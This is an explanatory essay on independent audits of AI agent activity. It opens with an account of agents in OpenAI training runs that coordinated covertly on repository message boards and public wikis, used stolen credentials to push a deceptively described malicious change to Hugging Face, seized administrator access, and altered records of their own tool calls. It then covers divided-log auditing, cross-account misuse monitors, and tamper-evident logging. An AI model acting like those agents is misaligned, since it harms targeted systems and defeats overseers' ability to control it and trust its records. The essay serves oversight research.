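The AI agents eventually searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attempts to delete messages and to warn humans. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had time to study only some of the material on large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

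The AI readers also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Wijk told The Indian Express that the most common fault was that the AI was "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

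GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they found no case of it. They judge that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. These doubts especially weaken some of their reassuring findings, such as the finding that agents only rarely reasoned about avoiding human detection, which comes from an AI reader that tended to interpret events from the agents' point of view.

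### What the other parties could see

OpenAI had much more evidence than the investigators. Its staff could examine security alerts, the affected computers and the training runs, and they reviewed the reasoning in past runs for earlier misconduct. They found that agents in training had left notes for one another in the repository from May onwards, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during one training run for the research model. These findings help explain where the behaviour came from, but they rest on OpenAI's own analysis because the agreement kept Wijk and colleagues from investigating that question.

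OpenAI had access to the records but did not understand them in time. On 27 June its staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the repository. They took it offline and made some repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents created the main message board for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

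Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the account from Hugging Face, the victim, included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text. Server evidence can establish what an intruder accessed or changed, but it doesn't contain the agents' private reasoning.

The two companies each had only part of the evidence, but they were able to link their investigations by matching a few details. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It also reported that the address of OpenAI's repository and the same outside storage account had appeared in its investigation.

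OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, which helped OpenAI's lawyers, checked key findings and advised on improvements. This description doesn't specify which logs CrowdStrike examined, so its involvement adds less assurance than a published account of its evidence would.

Other researchers worked from what the agents had left in public. On 31 July, while the METR and Redwood team was still on its first visit, the security company HiddenLayer published *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study of material the agents had stored on Hugging Face.

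| Party | Main evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and the main message board | Almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, training runs, security alerts and its own computers | Depended on Hugging Face for the victim's internal evidence |
| Hugging Face | Evidence from the systems under attack | Did not have the agents' reasoning in its own systems |
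| HiddenLayer | Material that agents had left in public | Public material omits most of the planning |

The parties also disagree about why the agents attacked. HiddenLayer thought they seemed to want the solution to the test, and OpenAI likewise writes that the models tried to find or steal solutions. The investigators had an AI reader classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' runs. It labeled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents probably did attack partly to steal answers, but someone who saw only the stolen files would have had little reason to suspect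 that the scorer mattered more.

### Criticism of the scope

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, one of the organisations involved, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

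The worst of that attack came on 19 July, six days after the investigators' records ended. Agents from a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also gained control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI that day. An investigator whose records stop on 13 July can see the earlier agents obtain administrator access, but not how other agents later used the keys and code.

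OpenAI gave the investigators a reason for each date: a model first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These limits suit a study of the Hugging Face attack better than an inquiry into how far the agents went or whether OpenAI had regained control. The early start made little practical difference because virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

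Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, objected to the restrictions more generally, pointing out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though companies in those industries also protect their intellectual property. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had invited the researchers in, supported publication of their report and would use the experience to improve its support for future investigations. The reply is a fair defence against the charge of secrecy, since OpenAI did volunteer a great deal, but it doesn't explain why no outsider examined the events of 19 July.

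METR and Redwood were open about the limits of their investigation. Redwood Research's summary lists the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure as out of scope. Forlini quotes METR thanking OpenAI for the data and saying that this "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. The investigators also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. More data would not have removed that conflict. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions.

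Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants to require companies to report such incidents; reporting is currently voluntary. Mandatory reporting would reveal more cases, but it would not by itself give an investigator the right to choose the dates or collect the logs. METR and Redwood had neither right, and their access grew from 30% of the activity to over 90% because OpenAI agreed to provide more.

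Four outsiders, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, have since found another case, which Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. OpenAI agents working on what seems to have been a web research test had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it is evidence of the wider pattern that the 29 July agreement had put out of scope.

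## What can an auditor see in one part, and what shows only across parts?

Wijk and colleagues learned some things about the Hugging Face attack from single transcripts, but they could reconstruct the agents' joint projects only by reading many transcripts alongside the message board. In a divided audit, auditors can likewise make some findings from one part of the logs, while others require several parts, and it helps to sort findings by how much the auditors have to tell one another.

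| Kind of finding | Examples | What the auditors must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Single-record | A prohibited output | Nothing |
| Summary | Total computing power, an error rate | A few numbers each |
| Relational | Coordination between agents, duplicated data, one person using several accounts | In the worst case, about as much as the lists they are comparing |

An auditor can do everything right and still miss relational findings. Ben may report truthfully that his third of the transcripts contains no sign of coordination. A reader who applies his report to the whole company makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means treating a partial unit of analysis as sufficient. Existing practice offers little protection against such errors. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the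 full system.

### Adding up totals

Auditors who each read one part can easily combine their summary findings. In the February example, Ana would count 60 failures in 3,000 transcripts, Ben 60 in 3,000, and Chloe 300 in 6,000, for a total of 420 in 12,000, or 3.5%. They need to exchange the counts and not just the rates, because averaging 2%, 2% and 5% would wrongly give 3%. Six numbers are enough, even for 12 million transcripts, where writing down a count would take at most 24 bits instead of the 14 needed for counts up to 12,000.

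Auditors can calculate total computing power the same way, with each auditor adding up the processor-hours in one part of the training log. They also have to agree on who counts a job that runs across the boundary between two parts.

Some totals can't be found by adding up the counts from each part, though. If Ana's transcripts come from 500 customers and Ben's also come from 500, together they have seen between 500 and 1,000 different customers. To find the exact number, they have to know which customers are in both parts, so this count is a relational finding.

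### Why comparing lists costs more

Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures this difference. Two people each have half the information needed to answer a question. They can compute for as long as they like, and only the number of bits they send each other counts.

Suppose a company has *n* accounts. Ana lists the accounts that did something odd in her part of the records, and Ben does the same for his. They want to know whether any account is on both lists. Theorists call this problem set disjointness. They can always solve it if Ana sends Ben *n* bits, one per account, with a 1 for each account on her list and a 0 for each of the others.

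A small case shows why they can't do better without risking a mistake. With three accounts, Ana has eight possible lists, from the empty list to all three accounts. For each one, suppose Ben has exactly the accounts that Ana lacks, so the correct answer is always "no overlap". Now suppose that two of these eight situations led to the same messages, for example these two:

- Ana has account 1, and Ben has accounts 2 and 3.
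- Ana has accounts 1 and 2, and Ben has account 3.

Then Ana with accounts 1 and 2 and Ben with accounts 2 and 3 would also exchange the same messages, because neither would see any difference from before. They would again conclude that there is no overlap, although both have account 2. The eight situations therefore need eight different exchanges, which takes three bits. With *n* accounts there are 2ⁿ situations, so the auditors need at least *n* bits.

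Even if the auditors use random numbers and only have to be right two times out of three, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case still grows in proportion to *n*. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this in 1992, as did Razborov, and the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) recommend it as the one result to remember from the field. The limit holds even when the two lists share at most one member, according to *On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage* (2014).

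One bit for each of a million accounts comes to 125 kilobytes, which is easy to send, but the theorem rules out a short report that settles the question. If a company lets each auditor take away only a page of conclusions, those pages can't guarantee that the auditors will detect a shared account, however they are written. For that guarantee, the auditors have to exchange something about as large as the lists, either openly or through cryptographic methods for private comparison.

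### When comparing is cheaper

The theorem covers the worst case, but auditors often face easier cases, partly because their lists may be short. Håstad and Wigderson proved that if each list has *m* members, the number of bits the auditors must exchange is proportional to *m*, however many accounts exist.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) outlines their method. Ana and Ben agree beforehand on a long series of random sets, each of which includes any given account with probability one half. Ana announces the number of the first set that contains all *m* accounts on her list. A random set does so with probability 1/2ᵐ, so she typically has to check about 2ᵐ sets, and the number takes about *m* bits to write. Ben then crosses out every account on his list that is outside the set, because Ana can't have it. If the lists have nothing in common, this removes about half of his accounts. Ben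 then announces the first set that contains all his remaining accounts, Ana crosses out accounts in the same way, and they continue taking turns. The messages get shorter as the lists shrink. A shared account never gets crossed out, so if accounts remain after many rounds, the lists overlap.

The theory ignores computing time, and searching through 2ᵐ sets is impractical for all but very short lists. In practice Ana would send the account numbers. For 1,000 suspicious accounts out of ten million, at 24 bits each, that is 3 kilobytes. Deciding which accounts are suspicious before seeing the other auditor's records is harder, because the customer who asked for an attack tool in harmless-looking pieces might not be on either auditor's list.

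Auditors can also send each other much less information if they can ask questions. If Ben suspects one account out of a million, he can identify it to Ana in 20 bits and she can answer in one bit. If Ana has to submit her report before Ben can ask, she must include something about every account, because she doesn't know which one he will ask about. A divided audit should therefore leave time for questions between the first findings and the final reports.

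A large overlap is easier to find than a small one. Suppose two auditors each have a training dataset of a million documents, and 100,000 documents are in both. If each auditor draws 1,000 documents at random, they will probably find no match, because the expected number is only 0.1. Instead, both can compute a hash of each document (a short fingerprint that depends only on its content) and keep the documents whose hash ends in three zeros. Each sample again has about 1,000 documents, but now any shared document in one sample is also in the other, so they should find about 100 matches. This method works only for exact copies, and it would miss a single shared document 999 times out of 1,000.

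Checking whether two lists are identical takes even less communication. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) states that, for strings of *K* bits and with random numbers allowed, the communication needed for this test is proportional to the logarithm of *K*, while set disjointness needs communication proportional to *K*. Two auditors can therefore confirm with very little communication that they have the same log, but not that their logs have no entries in common.

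All of this assumes that the auditors know what to match. Account numbers and exact copies are easy to match. But two requests that serve the same purpose in different words have no common identifier to send, so one person or system has to see both to connect them.

### What separation costs

If a computer divides the records at random among *k* auditors, two related records will go to the same auditor with probability 1/*k*, and three will with probability 1/*k*². With ten auditors, one of them will have both sides of an exchange only 10% of the time, and all of three related records only 1% of the time.

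Random division does the most harm when the event that matters happened only once, because repeated behaviour is much easier to catch. If agents made 30 separate exchanges, each with its own two records, the probability that both records of at least one exchange go to the same one of the ten auditors is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. On average, the auditors would see three complete exchanges. Because the division was random, they can multiply the number they see by ten to estimate the total, though an estimate based on three cases is rough.

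### What overlap buys

The auditors can recover every pair if they accept some repeated reading. Divide the records into seven blocks and give each of seven auditors three of them, as follows:

| Auditor | Blocks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 6, 7 |
| D | 2, 4, 6 |
| E | 2, 5, 7 |
| F | 3, 4, 7 |
| G | 3, 5, 6 |

Seven blocks form 21 pairs, and each pair goes to exactly one auditor, so some auditor has both of any two related records, whichever blocks they are in. If the auditors shared no blocks, the probability that one of them had both records would be one in seven.

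Each block now also has three readers. If each reader overlooks one prohibited output in ten, and they make their mistakes independently, all three will overlook the same output only once in a thousand cases. But the auditors together do 21 block readings instead of seven, and anyone who steals one auditor's share gets 43% of the records instead of 14%.

Groups of three or more related records may still be split between auditors. Seven blocks form 35 possible triples, and only the seven in the table go to a single auditor. If three related records are in blocks 1, 2 and 4, no auditor has all three. Auditor A has the first two, B has the first and third, and D has the second and third. They could piece together the group if each reported an unexplained connection between two records without waiting to find the third.

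No assignment can avoid the extra reading. Suppose there are *N* records and each of *k* auditors has a fraction *f* of them. One auditor then has *fN* records, which form about (*fN*)²/2 pairs. All the records together form about *N*²/2 pairs, so each auditor covers a fraction *f*² of them, and *k* auditors cover at most *kf*². To cover every pair, *kf*² must be at least 1, so *f* must be at least 1/√*k*. The auditors' total reading is *kf* times the size of the records, which is at least √*k* times. (If the shares are unequal, the largest must still be at least 1/√*k*.)

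The same reasoning for triples gives a minimum share of 1/∛*k*:

| Auditors | Chance that one auditor has a given pair, without overlap | Minimum share each, to cover all pairs | Total reading | Minimum share each, to cover all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 2 times | 63% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% | 5 times | 34% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 10 times | 22% |

These are lower limits, and an actual assignment usually needs slightly more. For seven auditors the limit is 38%, and the scheme above uses 43%.

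The 100 people who could read 1,300 long transcripts in a year would each need at least ten years to read enough that every pair of transcripts had a common reader. Covering every pair is therefore practical only for a small selection of records, or when machines do the reading. Even an auditor who has both records may miss the connection between them, since 4,000 transcripts form nearly eight million pairs.

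### Misuse across many accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models face the same difficulty in detecting customers who spread misuse over many conversations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three other AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on another's output. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, and a typical prompt just asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic recognised the pattern when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

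Much of the evidence connecting the accounts came from outside the conversations. Anthropic mentions shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. An auditor who received only the text, with payment details removed for privacy, could not have repeated this analysis. An auditor of one platform could not have repeated it either, because the traffic came through outside cloud companies as well as Anthropic's own service. Anthropic itself attributed the activity to the three developers, and it has a commercial interest in the matter.

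### Reading one user's history

The simplest improvement on judging each conversation separately is to look at everything one user has done. A request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give this example of harm that appears only in aggregate in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A program that scores each interaction for harmfulness would give every click a low score, and adding up the scores wouldn't help detect the click farm.

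In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described a system at Anthropic that keeps a text summary of each interaction instead of a score. A model condenses the interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and the model uses them to write a report on the user's overall behaviour, with references to representative interactions that a human can check. Company staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred, and 98% complete enough. The reports on overall behaviour were harder to grade, and Sumers and colleagues give no comparable percentage for them.

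Auditors could exchange such summaries, which would give a colleague far more information than a count while revealing less than the transcripts. But whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters without knowing what is in the other parts. A folder name that looks irrelevant in one transcript may be the only connection to another. Each summary also usually covers a single user account, so somebody with three accounts would appear in three summaries.

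Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a user's history helps detect misuse. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries and gave a detector up to 30 of the most suspicious ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3-70B as the detector, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for histories. With a smaller model they trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The gain depended heavily on the detector's ability to interpret the history. The experiment also assumed that the company could trace all of a user's queries to that user.

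### Searching across accounts

Two studies from 2026 drop that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model gives each request a suspiciousness score.
2. Another program converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
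3. The monitor places it in a cluster with earlier requests of similar meaning, whoever sent them.
4. If the request is highly suspicious, or if enough moderately suspicious ones have accumulated in its cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether they belong to one operation.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns, each spread over several accounts, in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75.0% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.72% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations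 for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the one that read single conversations caught 55%, and each wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

Comparing accounts helped, but less as the harmless traffic grew. In real traffic, probably far fewer than one in a hundred conversations are harmful, so most alarms would be false. Even in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means someone has to look at 400 innocent conversations. An auditor would also need to do more than catch one request, since they would want to know which other accounts belonged to the campaign.

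Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the company knows nothing about who sent a request. They trained a program to represent the fragments of one harmful plan as similar, even when the fragments are about different subjects, such as wiring and fertiliser. A second program recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict, which reduces false alarms on popular harmless questions. On a dataset of 3.62 million instructions, the system blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of the harmful plans it had not seen in training, and raised false alarms on under 0.2% of harmless requests. The same three AI models split up the plans for both training and testing, so the system may do worse on plans that people split up in other ways.

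These results suggest that auditors may be able to detect a connection between accounts without learning whose accounts they are. But both systems keep a common memory of the traffic from all accounts, which makes an audit harder to divide. If ten auditors each ran the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed on a random tenth of the traffic, each auditor's clusters would contain about a tenth of the evidence, and some would never reach the threshold for a closer look. Neither study tested such a division. The auditors could perhaps pool the numerical representations of the text but keep the text itself separate, although the representations also reveal something about what customers wrote.

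### Why pooling everything may not be enough

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether giving one AI reader the complete log would solve the problem, using 26 simulated attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records in three ways: one session at a time, the whole log at once, or only the 50 fragments that a ranking program scored as most informative. In a harder version of the test, individual sessions contained fewer signs of an attack.

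| What the model read | Attacks found, first version (of 26) | Attacks found, harder version (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The whole log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 | 19 | 3 |

In the harder version, the model found no more attacks when it read the whole log than when it read one session at a time, even though every log was short enough for it to take in at once. It did best with the selected fragments. This is a small study by one author at a company, using one family of models and prompts he had not tried to improve, so the exact ranking may not hold for other readers of the logs. But it suggests that an auditor responsible for connections between parts may do better with a few well-chosen records from each colleague than with everything. Choosing those records may be harder for the colleagues, who would each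 see only one part, than it was for the program that selected the fragments in this test, which had access to all the sessions.

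## How can auditors know that they hold the same, unaltered record?

If Ana sends Ben a transcript from her part of the log, Ben needs to know that it matches what the system saved. He also needs to know that he, Ana and Chloe all have parts of the same log, because the company could have given each of them a different version. Well-tested cryptographic methods can check both using less than a kilobyte of data per record, but only if someone fixed the log's contents before anyone had a reason to change them.

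### Hashes and chains

A hash, the short fingerprint that helps auditors find shared documents, can also show whether a record has changed. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a one-line message or a 14-terabyte checkpoint. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Matching hashes are therefore strong evidence that two copies are identical. File size is weak evidence because content can change without affecting it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a company that monitored public web pages and found 298 whose content had changed, 294 of which had the same number of bytes as before.

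A published hash is a commitment, since it fixes a record's content without revealing it. However, the content of a short record can be guessed. If a record can only be "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer should therefore add a random string to each record before hashing it.

Logging software can also protect the order of entries by linking them in a hash chain, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash. If someone changes entry 500, its hash and all later hashes change. The open-source library by Ojewale and colleagues works this way, and its checking program reports the first entry that breaks the chain.

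The last entry in the chain is unprotected because no entry follows it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the last event. If someone deletes the last 300 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what replaying the chain can show when they write that it lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

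Someone with full control of the storage can also change entry 500 and recalculate every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a chained log for AI agents, acknowledges that auditors can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere. Auditors therefore need at least one hash that the log's owner cannot change.

### A Merkle tree by hand

A chain is also awkward for an auditor who has only part of the records. To connect one record to the latest hash, the auditor would need every later entry, or at least the hash of each. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

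Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so suppose that a hash is a number from 0 to 99. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Four records have the hashes 12, 47, 85 and 31:

| Combine | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 3 × 85 + 7 × 31 = 472 | 72 |
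| Both pairs (root) | 3 × 65 + 7 × 72 = 699 | 99 |

Ben has record 3 and the published root, 99. To prove that his record is in the log, the log's operator gives him two numbers, 31 and 65, and tells him which side each goes on. Ben hashes his record and gets 85. He combines 85 with 31 to get 72, and then 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the root. This is an inclusion proof, and Ben did not have to see the other three records. If someone had altered his record so that its hash was 86, he would have got 75 and then 20 instead of 99.

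A consistency proof shows that records have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose Ben wrote down the root yesterday, when the log had three records. The third had no partner, so its hash went up a level unchanged, and the root was the last two digits of 3 × 65 + 7 × 85 = 790, which are 90. Today the operator gives him 65, 85 and 31. Ben combines 65 with 85 and gets yesterday's root. He then combines 85 with 31, combines 65 with the result, and gets today's root. The same 65 and 85 went into both roots, so the first three records have not changed and the fourth came after them.

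If there were only 100 possible hashes, a forger would soon find a false record with the same hash as the real one. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so such a search is hopeless.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree with 30 levels has room for 2³⁰ records, so an inclusion proof for a log of about a billion records needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. The hashes in such a proof would take up 864 bytes, so the larger figure presumably includes other data.

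### One root for divided records

In the February audit, the company could hash all 12,000 transcripts and publish the root and the total. The auditors should draw lots for who gets which transcript only after that. If they drew lots first, the company could find out which transcripts were going to its most capable auditor and edit them before publishing the root.

A tree of 12,000 transcripts has 14 levels of pairing, so each transcript comes with at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The proofs for one auditor's 4,000 transcripts total less than 2 megabytes. If Ana later sends Ben a transcript with its proof, he can check it against his own copy of the root without trusting her or asking the company. The three auditors can also use the published total to check that their parts add up to the whole log.

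Auditors can verify that a record belongs to the log before they have permission to read it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the tree contains only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. The system encrypts each event's contents with a separate key, so an auditor who investigates three events in a thousand gets three keys. However, the system derives these keys from a single key per batch of events, and anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

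The developer can hash every file in a checkpoint and sign the list of hashes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The hashes for ByteDance's checkpoint of 26,880 files would take up about 860 kilobytes, and a single hash of the list would reveal any change to it. An auditor who has only one file can then check it against the list. The list should also include the checkpoint's index.

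When software rearranges a checkpoint for fewer processors, the hashes in the file list change even though the weights are the same. The developer could avoid this problem by also hashing each complete tensor in a standard order. Copying errors can also mislead auditors, because the signed hash of an incomplete copy is still valid for that copy. The company that monitored web pages had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page, and 74 of the readings ended at exactly the tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes.

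### Different versions for different auditors

Suppose the company makes a second version of the log for Ben, replacing 40 embarrassing transcripts with harmless ones. It calculates a second root and gives it only to him, creating a split view. All of Ben's inclusion proofs succeed, and so do his consistency proofs as long as the company keeps extending both versions. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log at ten positions, and neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of the forks. They detected all ten by comparing the forked roots with roots they had already published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

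Auditors who know one another can compare roots. If Ana and Ben have different roots for the same 12,000 entries, at least one of them has a false version, and if the company signed both roots, they can use the signatures to prove it to anyone. If Ana's root covers only the first 11,000 entries, they can ask the company for a consistency proof from her root to Ben's. The company can't produce one if the two versions differ within those 11,000 entries.

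When auditors do not know one another or start at different times, outside witnesses can compare roots for them. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last root the witness signed, and auditors reject any root without enough signatures. Suppose there are ten witnesses and each root needs seven signatures. Two conflicting roots need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. A split view therefore fails if no more than three witnesses are dishonest. However, if four witnesses are offline, auditors cannot accept any new root.

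*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes witnesses that need little storage and never communicate with one another. They check only hashes and do not have to read the records, so a company could use witnesses it would never trust with customers' conversations.

### The precedent of website certificates

Certificate Transparency has tested much of this on the public internet. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for that domain to an impostor. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) explains that Certificate Transparency makes browsers reject certificates missing from public logs, so that domain owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested.

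The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published the design as RFC 6962 in 2013 and a second version, RFC 9162, in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The certificate authority sends a certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator signs a promise to add it, and the website shows this promise to browsers.
3. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the new root.
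4. Monitors read the new entries to find suspicious certificates, and auditors check the proofs.

Many newer logs publish their trees as ordinary files, from which anyone can calculate the proofs.

The design did not by itself prevent split views. *CertLedger* (2018) describes an attacker who has a false certificate and controls a log. The attacker shows the victim a version of the tree that contains the certificate, so the victim's checks succeed, but shows the monitors a version without it. RFC 6962 relies on browsers and servers to expose this by "gossiping", or telling one another which roots they have seen. *Think Global, Act Local* considers direct communication among users hard to build and to scale. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) also allows for malicious participants who spread messages of the attacker's choice.

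*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added witnesses to Google's log software so that they could catch a rewritten or forked log before, rather than after, browsers accepted its root. Older browsers could ignore the witnesses' signatures.

Accidents can damage a log too. In 2021 a single wrong bit changed the hash of one entry in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. DigiCert had already signed a root based on the wrong hash, so the entries no longer produced the published root, and repairing the hash would have looked like tampering. DigiCert had to start a new log. Websites could cope because certificates normally go into more than one log, but an AI developer with a single log would have no other log to rely on.

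AI logs also lack the outsiders who make Certificate Transparency useful. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot a false one in a public list. Agents' transcripts have to stay private, and nobody outside the company has a list of the tool calls an agent should have made.

### What a root cannot prove

A root fixes the log's contents only as of when the developer publishes the root, so a developer that waits a week can edit the log during that week. Entries may also be false from the start. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered records of tool calls in their own transcripts, and a hash taken afterwards would have protected the false version. A root also doesn't reveal events that nobody logged.

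*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain reveals that a record was false when it was written. The test used aider, a programming agent. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and made the harness falsify the record as it wrote. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

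Records can also be wrong without any interference. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, sometimes rejects a reply from the model, for example when it contains several tool calls. It then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none produced a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

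Their remedy is a second record, called a ledger, written by a separate process that the harness does not control. The process records the harness's traffic with the model, the programs it starts and the files it changes. The harness can't do its work without leaving traces in the ledger, so an auditor can compare the two records. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs.

In one test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. With the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they added more exceptions, it flagged only one. In a later, stricter test, the researchers fixed the rules for comparison before generating the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from 15 of them.

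The researchers gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false statements that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line repair stopped the repetition from working in the next round, but it wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness, which the original rule had passed.

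The ledger also has to cover what the agent does. In one test, a modified harness changed a failed result to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of messages also showed a pass. The separate record of programs showed the failure in all 11 runs where one occurred. But it contains only a program's exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), so it can't expose every change to the text of a result. All the tasks lasted seven minutes or less, so the method's performance on runs of several days is unknown.

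An outside writer helps only if it is independent of anyone who might want to falsify the record. The company that runs the sandbox can rewrite the ledger, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. Such a match is good evidence when a customer runs an agent on another company's model. It is weaker evidence when the developer is also the provider, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face tests, because both copies come from the same company.

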